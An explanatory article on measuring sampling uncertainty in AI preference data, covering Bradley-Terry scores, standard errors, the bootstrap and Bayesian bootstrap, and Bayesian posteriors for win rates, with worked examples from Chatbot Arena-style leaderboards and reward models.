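# Quantifying uncertainty from finite preference and feedback datasets used in AI training

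## Preference data and the uncertainty of a finite sample

Preference data record judgements about which of two AI outputs is better. Developers use them to train AI systems to give responses that people like, and evaluators use them to rank finished systems. The judges may be paid workers, volunteers or other AI models. Collecting judgements takes time and money, so every dataset is finite. A second dataset of the same size, collected in the same way, would contain different prompts, responses and judges, and would therefore produce a somewhat different model or ranking. Statisticians have methods for estimating how large such differences are likely to be, but whether these methods are accurate for preference data depends a good deal on how the data were produced.

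### What a comparison records

The basic record of preference data holds a prompt, two responses to it and a verdict. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that collects such records. A visitor types any prompt, two language models (programs that generate text) answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting.

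Paid labelling projects often ask for more detail. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an early Anthropic interface where labellers rated each pair of responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The developers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" response need not meet any absolute standard, since it is only the better of the two shown and both may be wrong. A record that keeps only a winner and a loser is called a preference comparison.

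Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the statistics, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that scores belong to single responses in training and to AI systems in evaluation. To train a language model, developers fit a reward model, which gives a score to any response to a prompt, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. In evaluation, each comparison counts as a win for the system whose response the judge preferred. The simplest summary is the win rate, the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons.

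### From verdicts to scores

Both uses usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were, so analysts fix the zero by convention, for instance by giving one system a score of 0. The formula also runs backwards. If system A beats system B 60% of the time, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

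A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function $r_\theta(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In practice it is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

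where $y_i^{+}$ is the chosen response in comparison $i$, $y_i^{-}$ is the rejected one and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores one response at 1.2 and its rival at 0.4. The lead is 0.8 and the predicted chance of a win is 69%. If the judge did prefer the higher-scored response, the comparison adds −ln 0.69 = 0.37 to the sum. If the judge preferred the other, it adds −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training moves the parameters to reduce that larger penalty. The final parameters are a compromise among the comparisons that happen to be in the dataset.

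The Bradley-Terry model improves precision by pooling votes across pairs of models. In January 2024 the Chatbot Arena dataset held 243,329 conversations with 50 models. Those models form 1,225 pairs, so the average pair had about 199 votes. Bradley-Terry estimates 49 score differences rather than 1,225 separate win probabilities, so votes on A against C and on C against B also help to estimate how A compares with B.

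Giving each response a score assumes that preferences fit a single ranking. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no list of scores can reproduce their preferences. More votes would narrow the error bars around the scores without removing the misfit, so a narrow error bar is not evidence that the model is right.

### One dataset out of many possible ones

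Estimating how much a result would change with different data requires an assumption about where that data would come from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. The observed average score is then an estimate of the average over that super-population, which is the quantity of interest. For preference data, the super-population must include responses and judges as well as prompts, because all three would differ in another draw.

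Chiang and colleagues apply the same idea to votes. They assume a joint distribution over the pair of models shown and the visitor's vote, and estimate the "population Bradley-Terry coefficients", the scores that minimise expected loss over that distribution. These scores are defined even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, in which case they are the best-fitting scores but may still fit some pairs badly. The distribution need not match how the votes were collected. Arena shows closely matched models more often because those pairs are harder to separate. To make the scores refer to all pairs equally, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown.

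The super-population is a modelling assumption, because the prompts in a real dataset are not random draws from an infinite pool. At best, the Arena votes represent further votes by similar visitors with similar questions. An error bar built on this assumption accounts for sampling variation, but not for differences between those visitors and a developer's intended users.

An evaluator can also drop the assumption and measure performance only on the items at hand. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. Either accuracy can be sensible to report, provided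 the evaluator says which it is. But a reward model's purpose is to score responses that were not in its training data, so how well it predicts the verdicts it was fitted to is of little interest.

### Split judges and missing data

A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the judgements themselves. If a prompt asks for a short poem and judges split 50/50 between two competent responses no matter how many judges compare them, a prediction of 50% is correct and more data will not sharpen it. The second is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more comparisons could reduce. If the dataset contains hardly any legal questions, the model may also predict 50% for two answers to a question on tenancy law, but only because the data don't show which answer judges would prefer.

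*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, includes a standard formula that separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability of $Y = 1$ under parameters $\theta$. Averaging over the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1 - p_\theta)\big]$$

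with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part after it. For the poems, every plausible parameter value gives $p_\theta$ = 0.5, and the variance is 0 + 0.25. For the legal question, suppose the data leave two equally plausible values, 0.1 and 0.9. The variance is then 0.16 + 0.09, which is also 0.25. The headline prediction and the total variance are identical in the two cases, so neither could tell a developer where new labels would be worth buying. More legal comparisons could shrink the 0.16 towards zero. More votes on the poems would change nothing.

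The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model one assumes. In *RewardUQ*, the reward is a fixed function and all the randomness is in the judge's verdict. Other researchers let the reward itself vary at random, which draws the predicted preferences towards 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both kinds of uncertainty more directly, using disagreement among several trained networks for epistemic uncertainty and the spread of repeated human annotations for aleatoric uncertainty. The division also depends on what the dataset records. A 50/50 split could come from two groups of judges who disagree with each other but are each unanimous. If the dataset recorded each judge's group, much of the apparent randomness would become a predictable difference between groups. Lambert warns that noisy labels may hide such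 differences between users.

Randomness in single votes does not put a floor under the uncertainty of an average, though it is easy to think so. Miller splits the variance of an average score over $n$ questions into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

He describes a model's answers to questions, but the same split applies to votes. For votes, $x$ is the share of all judges who would prefer system A on a given prompt, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single vote on prompt $i$. If those shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average vote variance is 1/6. Averaging the votes of two judges per prompt then cuts the total variance by a third, four judges cut it by half, and no number of judges can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, as far as the budget allows, but doesn't make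 the next single vote predictable.

### Standard errors and intervals

Suppose judges compare systems A and B on 1,000 prompts, once each, and A wins 600 times. The estimated win rate is 60%. Its standard error is the standard deviation that the estimate would show across repeated datasets of the same size. There is only one dataset, so the standard error has to come from a formula, and for outcomes of 0 or 1 it is

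$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} = 0.0155$$

or 1.55 percentage points. Because $n$ stands under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

This version of the formula assumes that every score is either 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. If A had 500 wins, 200 ties and 300 losses, and a tie counted as half a win, the win rate would still be 60%, but the scores would vary less and the standard error would be about 1.38 points. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the 0/1 formula for fractional scores, a mistake that tends to make error bars too wide.

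A confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated datasets. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For A and B, this gives 57.0% to 63.0%. An even split of 50% is more than six standard errors below the estimate, so chance alone is a poor explanation of A's lead. In Bradley-Terry terms, the lead is 0.405, with an interval from about 0.28 to 0.53.

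A 95% interval is meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated datasets, but the actual share, called its coverage, can be lower. If A had won 10 comparisons out of 10, the formula above would give a standard error of zero and an absurd interval from 100% to 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for win rates because its coverage is better near 0 and 1. For 10 wins out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For 600 out of 1,000, it runs from 56.9% to 63.0%, nearly the same as the interval from the formula above.

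A 95% credible interval contains the true win rate with 95% posterior probability, given a prior (a distribution describing which values were plausible before seeing the data) and a model of how the data arose. Analysts cannot interpret a 95% confidence interval this way. With 1,000 comparisons and a weak prior, the two intervals are nearly the same, but with ten comparisons the choice of prior can change the credible interval substantially.

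The same applies to reward models, with a response's score in place of the win rate. *RewardUQ* defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that gives each response a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 each carry a margin of 0.3. The lead could then be as small as 0.2 or as large as 1.4, and the predicted chance of a win ranges from 55% to 80%. These extremes assume that the two scores are off by the full margin in opposite directions. If another dataset would have raised both scores by the same amount, the predicted preference would not have changed, so the range may well be too wide.

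Sampling error is often large relative to the differences that people care about. According to *evalci* (2026), which documents a software library for these calculations, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand test items is frequently within sampling error. For example, if two models each score around 60% on separate samples of 3,000 items, each score has a standard error of 0.89 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.26 points. A 2-point gap is then 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces the standard error of the difference, because the same items tend to be hard for both.

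Dividing by $n$ also requires the comparisons to be independent, meaning that once the true win rate is known, learning the outcome of one comparison would not change the probabilities for another. The variance of an average contains a term for every comparison and a further term for every pair of comparisons that vary together, and independence makes all the pair terms zero. Fang and colleagues list the independence of outcomes, given which items are compared, among the usual assumptions of Bradley-Terry analysis. The standard error of 1.55 points and the interval from 57.0% to 63.0% depend on independence too.

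## Resampling and reweighting the examples: the bootstrap and the Bayesian bootstrap

A win rate is an average, so its standard error has a short formula. A Bradley-Terry score comes from an optimisation over all the pairs at once, and a reward model's score for a response is the output of a trained neural network. Statisticians have derived standard errors for Bradley-Terry scores, but each new quantity needs its own derivation, and many quantities have no usable one. The bootstrap uses computation instead. An analyst builds many artificial datasets from the real one, repeats the whole calculation on each, and measures how much the results vary.

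### Redrawing the dataset

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the procedure. For a dataset of $n$ examples, the usual version goes as follows:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random from the dataset, returning each one before drawing the next. The resulting resample contains some examples several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the quantity of interest on the resample, exactly as on the original data.
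3. Repeat both steps many times, often 1,000 or more.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Ideally the analyst would draw new datasets from the super-population, but only one dataset exists. Efron's idea was to treat that dataset as the super-population and draw new datasets from it. The distance between a resampled estimate and the original estimate then stands in for the distance between the original estimate and the true value. This approximation improves as $n$ grows, because the proportions in the dataset get closer to those in the super-population.

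The bootstrap needs no simulation for system A's 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons. Each draw is a win with probability 0.6, so the number of wins in a resample follows a binomial distribution with mean 600 and standard deviation 15.5. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 570 and 630 wins, which gives an interval from 57.0% to 63.0%, the same as the formula's. Efron used this two-outcome case as his simplest example.

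The bootstrap is more useful when the data include more than wins and losses. Suppose again that A had 500 wins, 200 ties and 300 losses, and that a tie counts as half a win. The resamples contain ties in roughly the original proportion, and the win rate varies across them with a standard deviation of 1.38 percentage points. The analyst gets the right answer without having to notice that the 0/1 formula no longer applies.

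Using a finite number of resamples adds simulation noise. If the resampled estimates are roughly normal, $B$ resamples estimate the standard error with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(B-1)}$, which is 2% for 1,000 resamples, 7% for 100 and 24% for 10. More resamples reduce this noise but do not narrow the interval, whose width depends on the number of real examples.

A small dataset also makes the error bar itself unreliable, however many resamples the analyst takes. Efron simulated 200 samples of 13 values each and used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of the sample median. The correct answer was 0.95. The bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 but had a standard deviation of 0.31, so an individual estimate could easily be a third too large or too small.

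### Ratings for three systems

Suppose 300 votes compare systems A, B and C. A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A beats C in 60 of 80, and B beats C in 80 of 120. With C's score fixed at 0, the Bradley-Terry scores are 1.10 for A and 0.69 for B. (These numbers happen to fit the model perfectly: the odds of 1.5 for A over B and 2 for B over C multiply to the observed 3 for A over C.)

To bootstrap the scores, the analyst draws 300 votes from the 300, with replacement, and fits the model again. One resample might contain 104 votes on A and B, of which A wins 58; 77 on A and C, of which A wins 60; and 119 on B and C, of which B wins 75. The refitted scores are 1.02 for A and 0.66 for B, so A's lead over B falls from 0.41 to 0.36. Another resample would move the scores differently. Over many resamples the leads would have roughly the following spread, calculated here from the large-sample formula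 that the bootstrap approximates:

| Lead | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.74 |
| A over C | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.73 to 1.47 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.37 to 1.02 |

The 100 direct votes between A and B alone would give a standard error of 0.20 for the difference between A and B. Adding the votes involving C lowers it to 0.17, the same as 140 direct votes would give. The analyst doesn't have to calculate this gain separately, because every refit uses all the votes.

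We can also use the same resamples to check how stable the ranking is. A scores above B in about 99% of them, and B almost always scores above C. Strictly, the bootstrap describes how estimates vary around a fixed truth, so the 99% is not the probability that A is better than B. The Bayesian bootstrap gives such a probability with a small change to the resampling.

### Why a resample holds about 63.2% of the examples

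A single draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/n$. All $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \rightarrow e^{-1} \approx 0.368$$

as $n$ grows. On average a resample therefore contains 63.2% of the distinct examples. The limit arrives quickly: the share is 65.1% for $n = 10$ and already 63.2% for $n = 1{,}000$. In a large dataset about 37% of the examples appear once in a resample, 18% appear twice and 8% appear three times or more.

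The missing examples cause no trouble for an average, but they can matter a great deal for a system with few votes. Suppose a new system on a leaderboard has won five votes and lost one. The loss is missing from 37% of resamples, which leaves the system with a perfect record. A higher Bradley-Terry score always makes a perfect record more probable, so no finite score fits best, and the calculation fails unless the analyst adds a constraint.

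### From counts to continuous weights

Drawing with replacement amounts to giving each example a random whole-number weight. If example $i$ appears $C_i$ times, the resampled win rate is the average of the original verdicts, with weights $C_i/n$. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, use this description to connect five versions of the bootstrap, which differ in how they generate the randomness and what they compute from it.

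Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, replaced the whole-number weights with continuous ones. His weights follow the Dirichlet(1, ..., 1) distribution, which makes every set of $n$ non-negative weights with a sum of 1 equally likely. Generating them takes two steps. The analyst draws $n$ independent numbers $e_1, \dots, e_n$ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and divides each by their total:

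$$w_i = \frac{e_i}{e_1 + \dots + e_n}$$

If A won only the first two of four comparisons, its win rate in the raw data is 50%. Suppose the exponential draws are 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 1.6. Dividing each by their total, 4, gives weights of 0.05, 0.375, 0.175 and 0.40, so A's weighted win rate is 0.05 + 0.375, or 42.5%. The analyst repeats this with fresh weights and reads off the percentiles as before.

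Every weight is positive, so every example contributes to every draw. The new system with five wins and one loss keeps its loss in each draw, sometimes with a very small weight, so its score stays finite.

### What the weights mean

Rubin's weights express a posterior distribution over the make-up of the super-population. In *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, Aitkin (2008) explains the construction by sorting a population into its distinct values, each with an unknown share. For preference data, a value would be a complete record of prompt, responses and verdict. The sample provides a count for each value, and Rubin's prior adds nothing to the counts. If all $n$ records are different, each has a count of 1, and the posterior distribution of their shares is Dirichlet(1, ..., 1).

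Suppose one of 1,000 comparisons concerns tenancy law. The best guess is that it represents a thousandth of the super-population, but its weight has a 95% credible interval from 0.0025% to 0.37%. Tenancy questions could be very rare and have turned up by luck, or they could be almost four times as common as in the dataset. Each draw weights all 1,000 records together to give one possible makeup of the super-population. If A's lead depends on a handful of unusual prompts, it will shrink or vanish in the draws that give those prompts little weight.

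For A's 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the combined weight of the wins follows a beta distribution with parameters 600 and 400. Its central 95% runs from 57.0% to 63.0%, the same numbers again, but given the prior, this range is interpreted as a credible interval rather than a confidence interval.

Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, concluded that reading an ordinary bootstrap histogram as a posterior "isn't so incorrect after all". He proved that, in large samples and for well-behaved quantities, Efron's bootstrap, Rubin's version, an exact Bayesian analysis and the classical formulas lead to the same inferences to first order, which means that their differences shrink faster than the intervals do. On this argument, the 99% for A over B is a reasonable approximate posterior probability, given a prior that contains almost no information.

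### The two variances for a mean

The agreement is easy to check for an average. Let $x_i$ be the score of comparison $i$, and let $S^2$ be the mean squared deviation of the scores from their average. In both methods every weight has the same variance $v$, every pair of weights has the same covariance $c$, and the weights sum to 1. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = (v - c)\, n S^2$$

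Under Efron's resampling, $v = (n-1)/n^3$ and $c = -1/n^3$, so the variance of the average is $S^2/n$. Under Rubin's weights, $v = (n-1)/\big(n^2(n+1)\big)$ and $c = -1/\big(n^2(n+1)\big)$, so the variance is $S^2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 comparisons, the two standard errors are 1.549 and 1.548 percentage points.

Efron's bootstrap and Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap both give standard errors that are too small on average, because deviations from the sample's own mean understate deviations from the true mean. The usual correction gives a squared standard error of $S^2/(n-1)$. With ten comparisons, Efron's standard error is 5% below the corrected one and Rubin's is 10% below.

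The two distributions also differ in shape, and Hjort calculated that Rubin's posterior is about twice as skewed as the bootstrap distribution. If A wins 9 of 10 comparisons, Efron's method gives an interval from 70% to 100%, and Rubin's gives 66% to 99.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from 60% to 98%. Both bootstraps put the lower end higher than Wilson does, and neither is a safe default for ten comparisons.

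### Other random weights

The exact distribution of the weights matters surprisingly little. Suppose the analyst gives each example an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and computes the weighted average $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$. Its deviation from the ordinary average is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x})}{\sum_i w_i} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x})$$

because the weights sum to roughly $n$. The weights are independent, so the variance of the right-hand side is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = S^2/n$. Only the variance of the weights entered this calculation. Exponential weights have mean 1 and variance 1, as do Poisson counts with mean 1. So do weights that are 0 or 2 with equal chance, which means tossing a coin for each example and either dropping it or counting it double.

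| Weights | Share of examples used in a draw | Variance of an average |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from drawing with replacement | about 63.2% | $S^2/n$ |
| Independent Poisson counts with mean 1 | about 63.2% | about $S^2/n$ |
| Normalised exponential draws | 100% | $S^2/(n+1)$ |
| 0 or 2 with equal chance | about 50% | about $S^2/n$ |

Lopes and colleagues cite a general 1993 theorem by Præstgaard and Wellner showing that such schemes work in large samples if the weights meet certain conditions, which they do in both Efron's and Rubin's versions. The equivalence concerns spread, though, and the schemes still behave differently when a result depends on a few examples. With weights of 0 or 2, for example, the new system's single loss disappears in half of the draws.

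The weights do need the right variance to give accurate standard errors. Lopes and colleagues estimated the median of 50 skewed values with several schemes. Efron's bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.138 and Rubin's gave 0.141. Dirichlet weights with each parameter set to 1/2 instead of 1, which roughly doubles the variance of the weights, gave 0.202. Error bars from this scheme would be 1.43 times as wide as Rubin's, close to the factor of √2 expected from doubling the variance.

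### Any model fitted by minimising a loss

The same weights can go into the training objective of a model. In 2019 Lyddon, Holmes and Walker published a method that they named the loss-likelihood bootstrap. Sabbagh and Stephens (2026), in *Posterior Uncertainty for Targeted Parameters in Bayesian Bootstrap Procedures*, restate it as an algorithm. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ under parameters $\theta$. For draw $b$, the analyst generates Dirichlet weights and computes

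$$\theta^{(b)} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{(b)}\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

The minimisers together approximate a posterior distribution for the parameters that would minimise the average loss over the super-population. Sabbagh and Stephens call such a quantity a targeted parameter, because the analyst defines it by choosing a loss and need not believe that the model generated the data. The population Bradley-Terry scores that Chiang and colleagues estimate for Chatbot Arena are an example.

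According to the theorem that Sabbagh and Stephens take from the 2019 work, the spread of the draws around the estimate matches, in large samples, the spread of the estimate around the target across repeated datasets. Both have covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\, J^{-1} I J^{-1}$$

where $J$ is the average curvature of the loss and $I$ measures how much the gradients vary from example to example. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, since $I$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. If the model is true and the loss is its negative log-likelihood, $I$ equals $J$ and the expression reduces to $J^{-1}/n$, the textbook formula. If the model is false, the textbook formula can be wrong in either direction.

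In the example with ties, A's lead in Bradley-Terry terms is 0.405, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The textbook formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1/(0.24 \times 1000)}$, or 0.065. But the model does not allow for half-points, and the variance of the gradients, $I$, is 0.19 rather than the 0.24 it implies. The sandwich formula corrects for this and gives 0.057. Both bootstraps give about the same value without requiring the analyst to compute $I$ or $J$.

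Sabbagh and Stephens extend the approach to an estimate that depends on a second quantity estimated from the same data. They apply it in medicine, where an estimated treatment effect relies on an estimated probability of receiving the treatment. A leaderboard would have a similar problem if it weighted votes by the probability of showing each pair and its operators had to estimate those probabilities from the votes.

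### How Chatbot Arena chose its intervals

Chiang and colleagues compared two ways to put error bars on Bradley-Terry scores when they described Chatbot Arena (now Arena) in 2024. The pivot bootstrap uses the distances of the resampled scores from the original ones, while the sandwich formula needs only one fit. They tested both methods by replaying 213,576 historical votes, taking the scores from the full set as the truth, and by simulating votes from known scores.

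The sandwich and bootstrap intervals often looked the same. In the replay, the sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap intervals in small samples, but more stable. In large samples they were narrower, which is why Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich formula. Narrower intervals are only an improvement if their coverage holds up, and in the simulations coverage stayed close to the intended level regardless of the number of models. However, each setting had only 20 simulated datasets, and the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The experiment is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot reveal errors caused by, say, repeated votes from the same visitor, and the real dataset had about 2.7 conversations per user.

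Arena's original method ranked systems using these intervals. A system's rank was 1 plus the number of systems whose lower bounds lay above its upper bound. For this ranking, Chiang and colleagues widened the intervals so that, with the stated probability, all of them would contain their true scores at once. This limits the chance that any system is placed below its true rank.

Even without the widening, the rule ranks A and B joint first and C third among the three systems above. A's interval starts at 0.73 and B's ends at 1.02, so they overlap. Yet the interval for the difference between A and B runs from 0.07 to 0.74, which excludes zero. This happens because both scores are relative to C. A resample with many losses by C raises the scores of A and B together, which widens both intervals but affects the gap between them much less. Overlapping intervals on a leaderboard are therefore weak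 evidence that two systems are equal, and bootstrapping the difference directly is a better way to compare a particular pair.

### The cost for reward models

For a reward model, $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on one preference comparison. A developer could multiply each comparison's loss by a random weight, train the model, record its scores for the responses of interest, and repeat with new weights. The recorded scores would give an interval for each response. They would also show how the scores of two responses vary together, which affects the uncertainty of the predicted preference between them.

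Each draw requires a complete training run. Lopes and colleagues point out that 1,000 draws typically take seconds for regression models, because each needs only the optimisation that produced the original estimate. For a reward model with billions of parameters, that optimisation takes most of the compute. Researchers who bootstrap reward models therefore train only a handful of them. With ten draws, the estimated standard error is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

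Splitting the data is one way to reduce the computation each fit needs. Barrientos and Peña (2017), in *Bayesian Bootstraps for Massive Data*, divide a dataset of $n$ examples into subsets of size $b$, run a Bayesian bootstrap in each and average the interval widths or variances. Intervals from a subset would normally be too wide by a factor of $\sqrt{n/b}$. They correct for this by drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to $n/b$, which makes the weights vary less, as if each example had appeared $n/b$ times. With 240,000 votes in 24 subsets, each fit uses 10,000 votes. The method suits Bradley-Terry scores if every system has enough votes in each subset, but it suits reward models less well, because a large network trained on a twenty-fourth of the comparisons may learn something quite different from one trained on all of them.

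The theorem behind the weighted-loss bootstrap does not guarantee the method's coverage for large reward models. It assumes a fixed number of parameters, a growing dataset and a well-defined minimum. A large reward model can have far more parameters than comparisons, and many settings of those parameters may fit the data about equally well. Training also depends on the random order of the examples and on when the developer stops, so two runs with identical example weights can produce different models. Differences between draws therefore reflect both the data and the training procedure. If the network is flexible enough to fit every verdict, reweighting may also change the result less than the theory predicts, because the network can fit comparisons with small weights as well as those with large ones. The method remains usable, but developers would have to measure its coverage on data with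 known answers.

### Where both methods fail

Rubin warned in his original paper that both bootstraps rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that the results are generally sensitive to them. For preference data, the most consequential assumption is independence. Barrientos and Peña explicitly assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Both methods redraw or reweight examples one at a time, so if one judge supplied 50 of the comparisons, they treat those votes as though 50 different people had cast them. The cluster bootstrap addresses this problem by redrawing whole groups of related examples.

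Resampling also fails for some quantities because they change too abruptly. Lopes and colleagues list the sample maximum among the bootstrap's known failures, along with heavy-tailed data and problems with very many dimensions. Ranks have a similar weakness. If systems A and B are truly equal, the share of resamples in which A is ahead depends on which did better in the original data. Across repeated datasets, that share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, rather than staying near 50%. In one dataset in ten, one of the two equal systems will be ahead in more than 95% of the resamples.

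A harder limitation is that neither method can produce an example unlike those already in the dataset. Aitkin quotes Rubin's own objections that the model effectively assumes every possible value has already appeared, and that it treats the shares of similar values as unrelated when expecting them to be similar would often be more sensible. Aitkin nevertheless found that the method performed about as well as standard ones when he estimated average family income from samples of 40. But average income is a favourable case, because unseen incomes mostly lie between or near the observed ones.

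Gaps in the sample matter more with preference data. A type of prompt that makes up one thousandth of the super-population will be missing from 37% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons, by the same calculation that gave the 63.2%. If the dataset has no questions on tenancy law, every resample lacks them too. The refitted reward models will still score answers about tenancy law, and those scores may differ from one refit to the next. But the differences come from how each network extrapolates from other subjects, so their size need not reflect the real uncertainty about what judges would prefer.

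Hjort's version of the Bayesian bootstrap can go beyond the observed data. The analyst specifies a guess at the population and decides that it is worth $a$ examples. With $n$ observed examples, each draw comes from the guess with probability $a/(a+n)$ and from the data otherwise. If the dataset has 1,000 comparisons and the guess is worth 50, about 5% of each resample would come from the guess. Such a guess is easy to write down for incomes, but for preference data somebody would have to supply plausible prompts, responses and verdicts for subjects that the dataset does not cover. The resulting intervals would be only as good as those invented examples.

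The limitation also affects a dataset as simple as 20 comparisons that A always wins. Every resample contains 20 wins, and every set of weights gives a win rate of 100%, so both methods produce an interval of zero width. Yet a system with a true win rate of 86% would win 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, and the Wilson interval extends down to 84%. More resamples cannot help, because neither method allows for a loss when the data contain none. To get a sensible interval from these data, the analyst has to assume in advance that losses are possible, as a prior does.

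## Posterior distributions from a prior and a likelihood

After 20 wins in 20 comparisons, the true win rate may still be below 100%, so a sensible interval has to include lower values. Bayesian methods account for this with a prior distribution over the possible win rates. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data at each win rate) and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

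### Win rates

With $k$ wins in $n$ comparisons, the likelihood of a win rate $p$ is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. A uniform prior makes every win rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible, and the posterior is then

$$p \mid k, n \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

The distribution Beta($a$, $b$) has mean $a/(a+b)$ and gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. For 20 wins out of 20, the posterior is Beta(21, 1), and the probability that the win rate lies below a value $x$ is $x^{21}$. Setting $x^{21}$ to 2.5% and 97.5% and solving for $x$ gives a central 95% interval from 83.9% to 99.9%. The posterior mean is 95.5%.

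The central interval cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, so it leaves out 100%, the value with the highest posterior density. An analyst who wants to include that value can instead report the 95% of the distribution where the density is highest, which runs from 86.7% to 100%.

The Bayesian bootstrap's posterior for 600 wins in 1,000 was Beta(600, 400), whereas a uniform prior gives Beta(601, 401). The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding one win and one loss to the data. This hardly matters in a dataset this large, and the interval still runs from 56.9% to 63.0%. But after 20 straight wins, the interval has width only because of the added loss.

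A stronger prior such as Beta(10, 10), which concentrates on win rates near 50%, adds ten wins and ten losses to the observed counts. After 20 wins out of 20, the posterior mean would be 75%, with an interval from 61% to 87%. After 600 wins out of 1,000, the interval would be 56.8% to 62.8%, almost the same as with the uniform prior. An analyst with only 20 comparisons should therefore report the prior along with the interval.

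No prior is neutral on every scale. A uniform prior on the win rate $p$ is not uniform on the Bradley-Terry lead, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. It puts 95% of its probability on leads between −3.66 and 3.66. A flat prior on the lead is equivalent to adding no wins or losses to the data, and it gives no valid posterior after 20 straight wins. After the same 20 wins, the uniform prior on the win rate gives a 95% credible interval of 1.65 to 6.72 for the lead, even though no finite lead maximizes the likelihood.

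The posterior also gives the probability that one system is better than another. If A wins 12 of 20 comparisons, the posterior is Beta(13, 9), and the probability that A's true win rate exceeds 50% is 81%.

### Coverage in simulated evaluations

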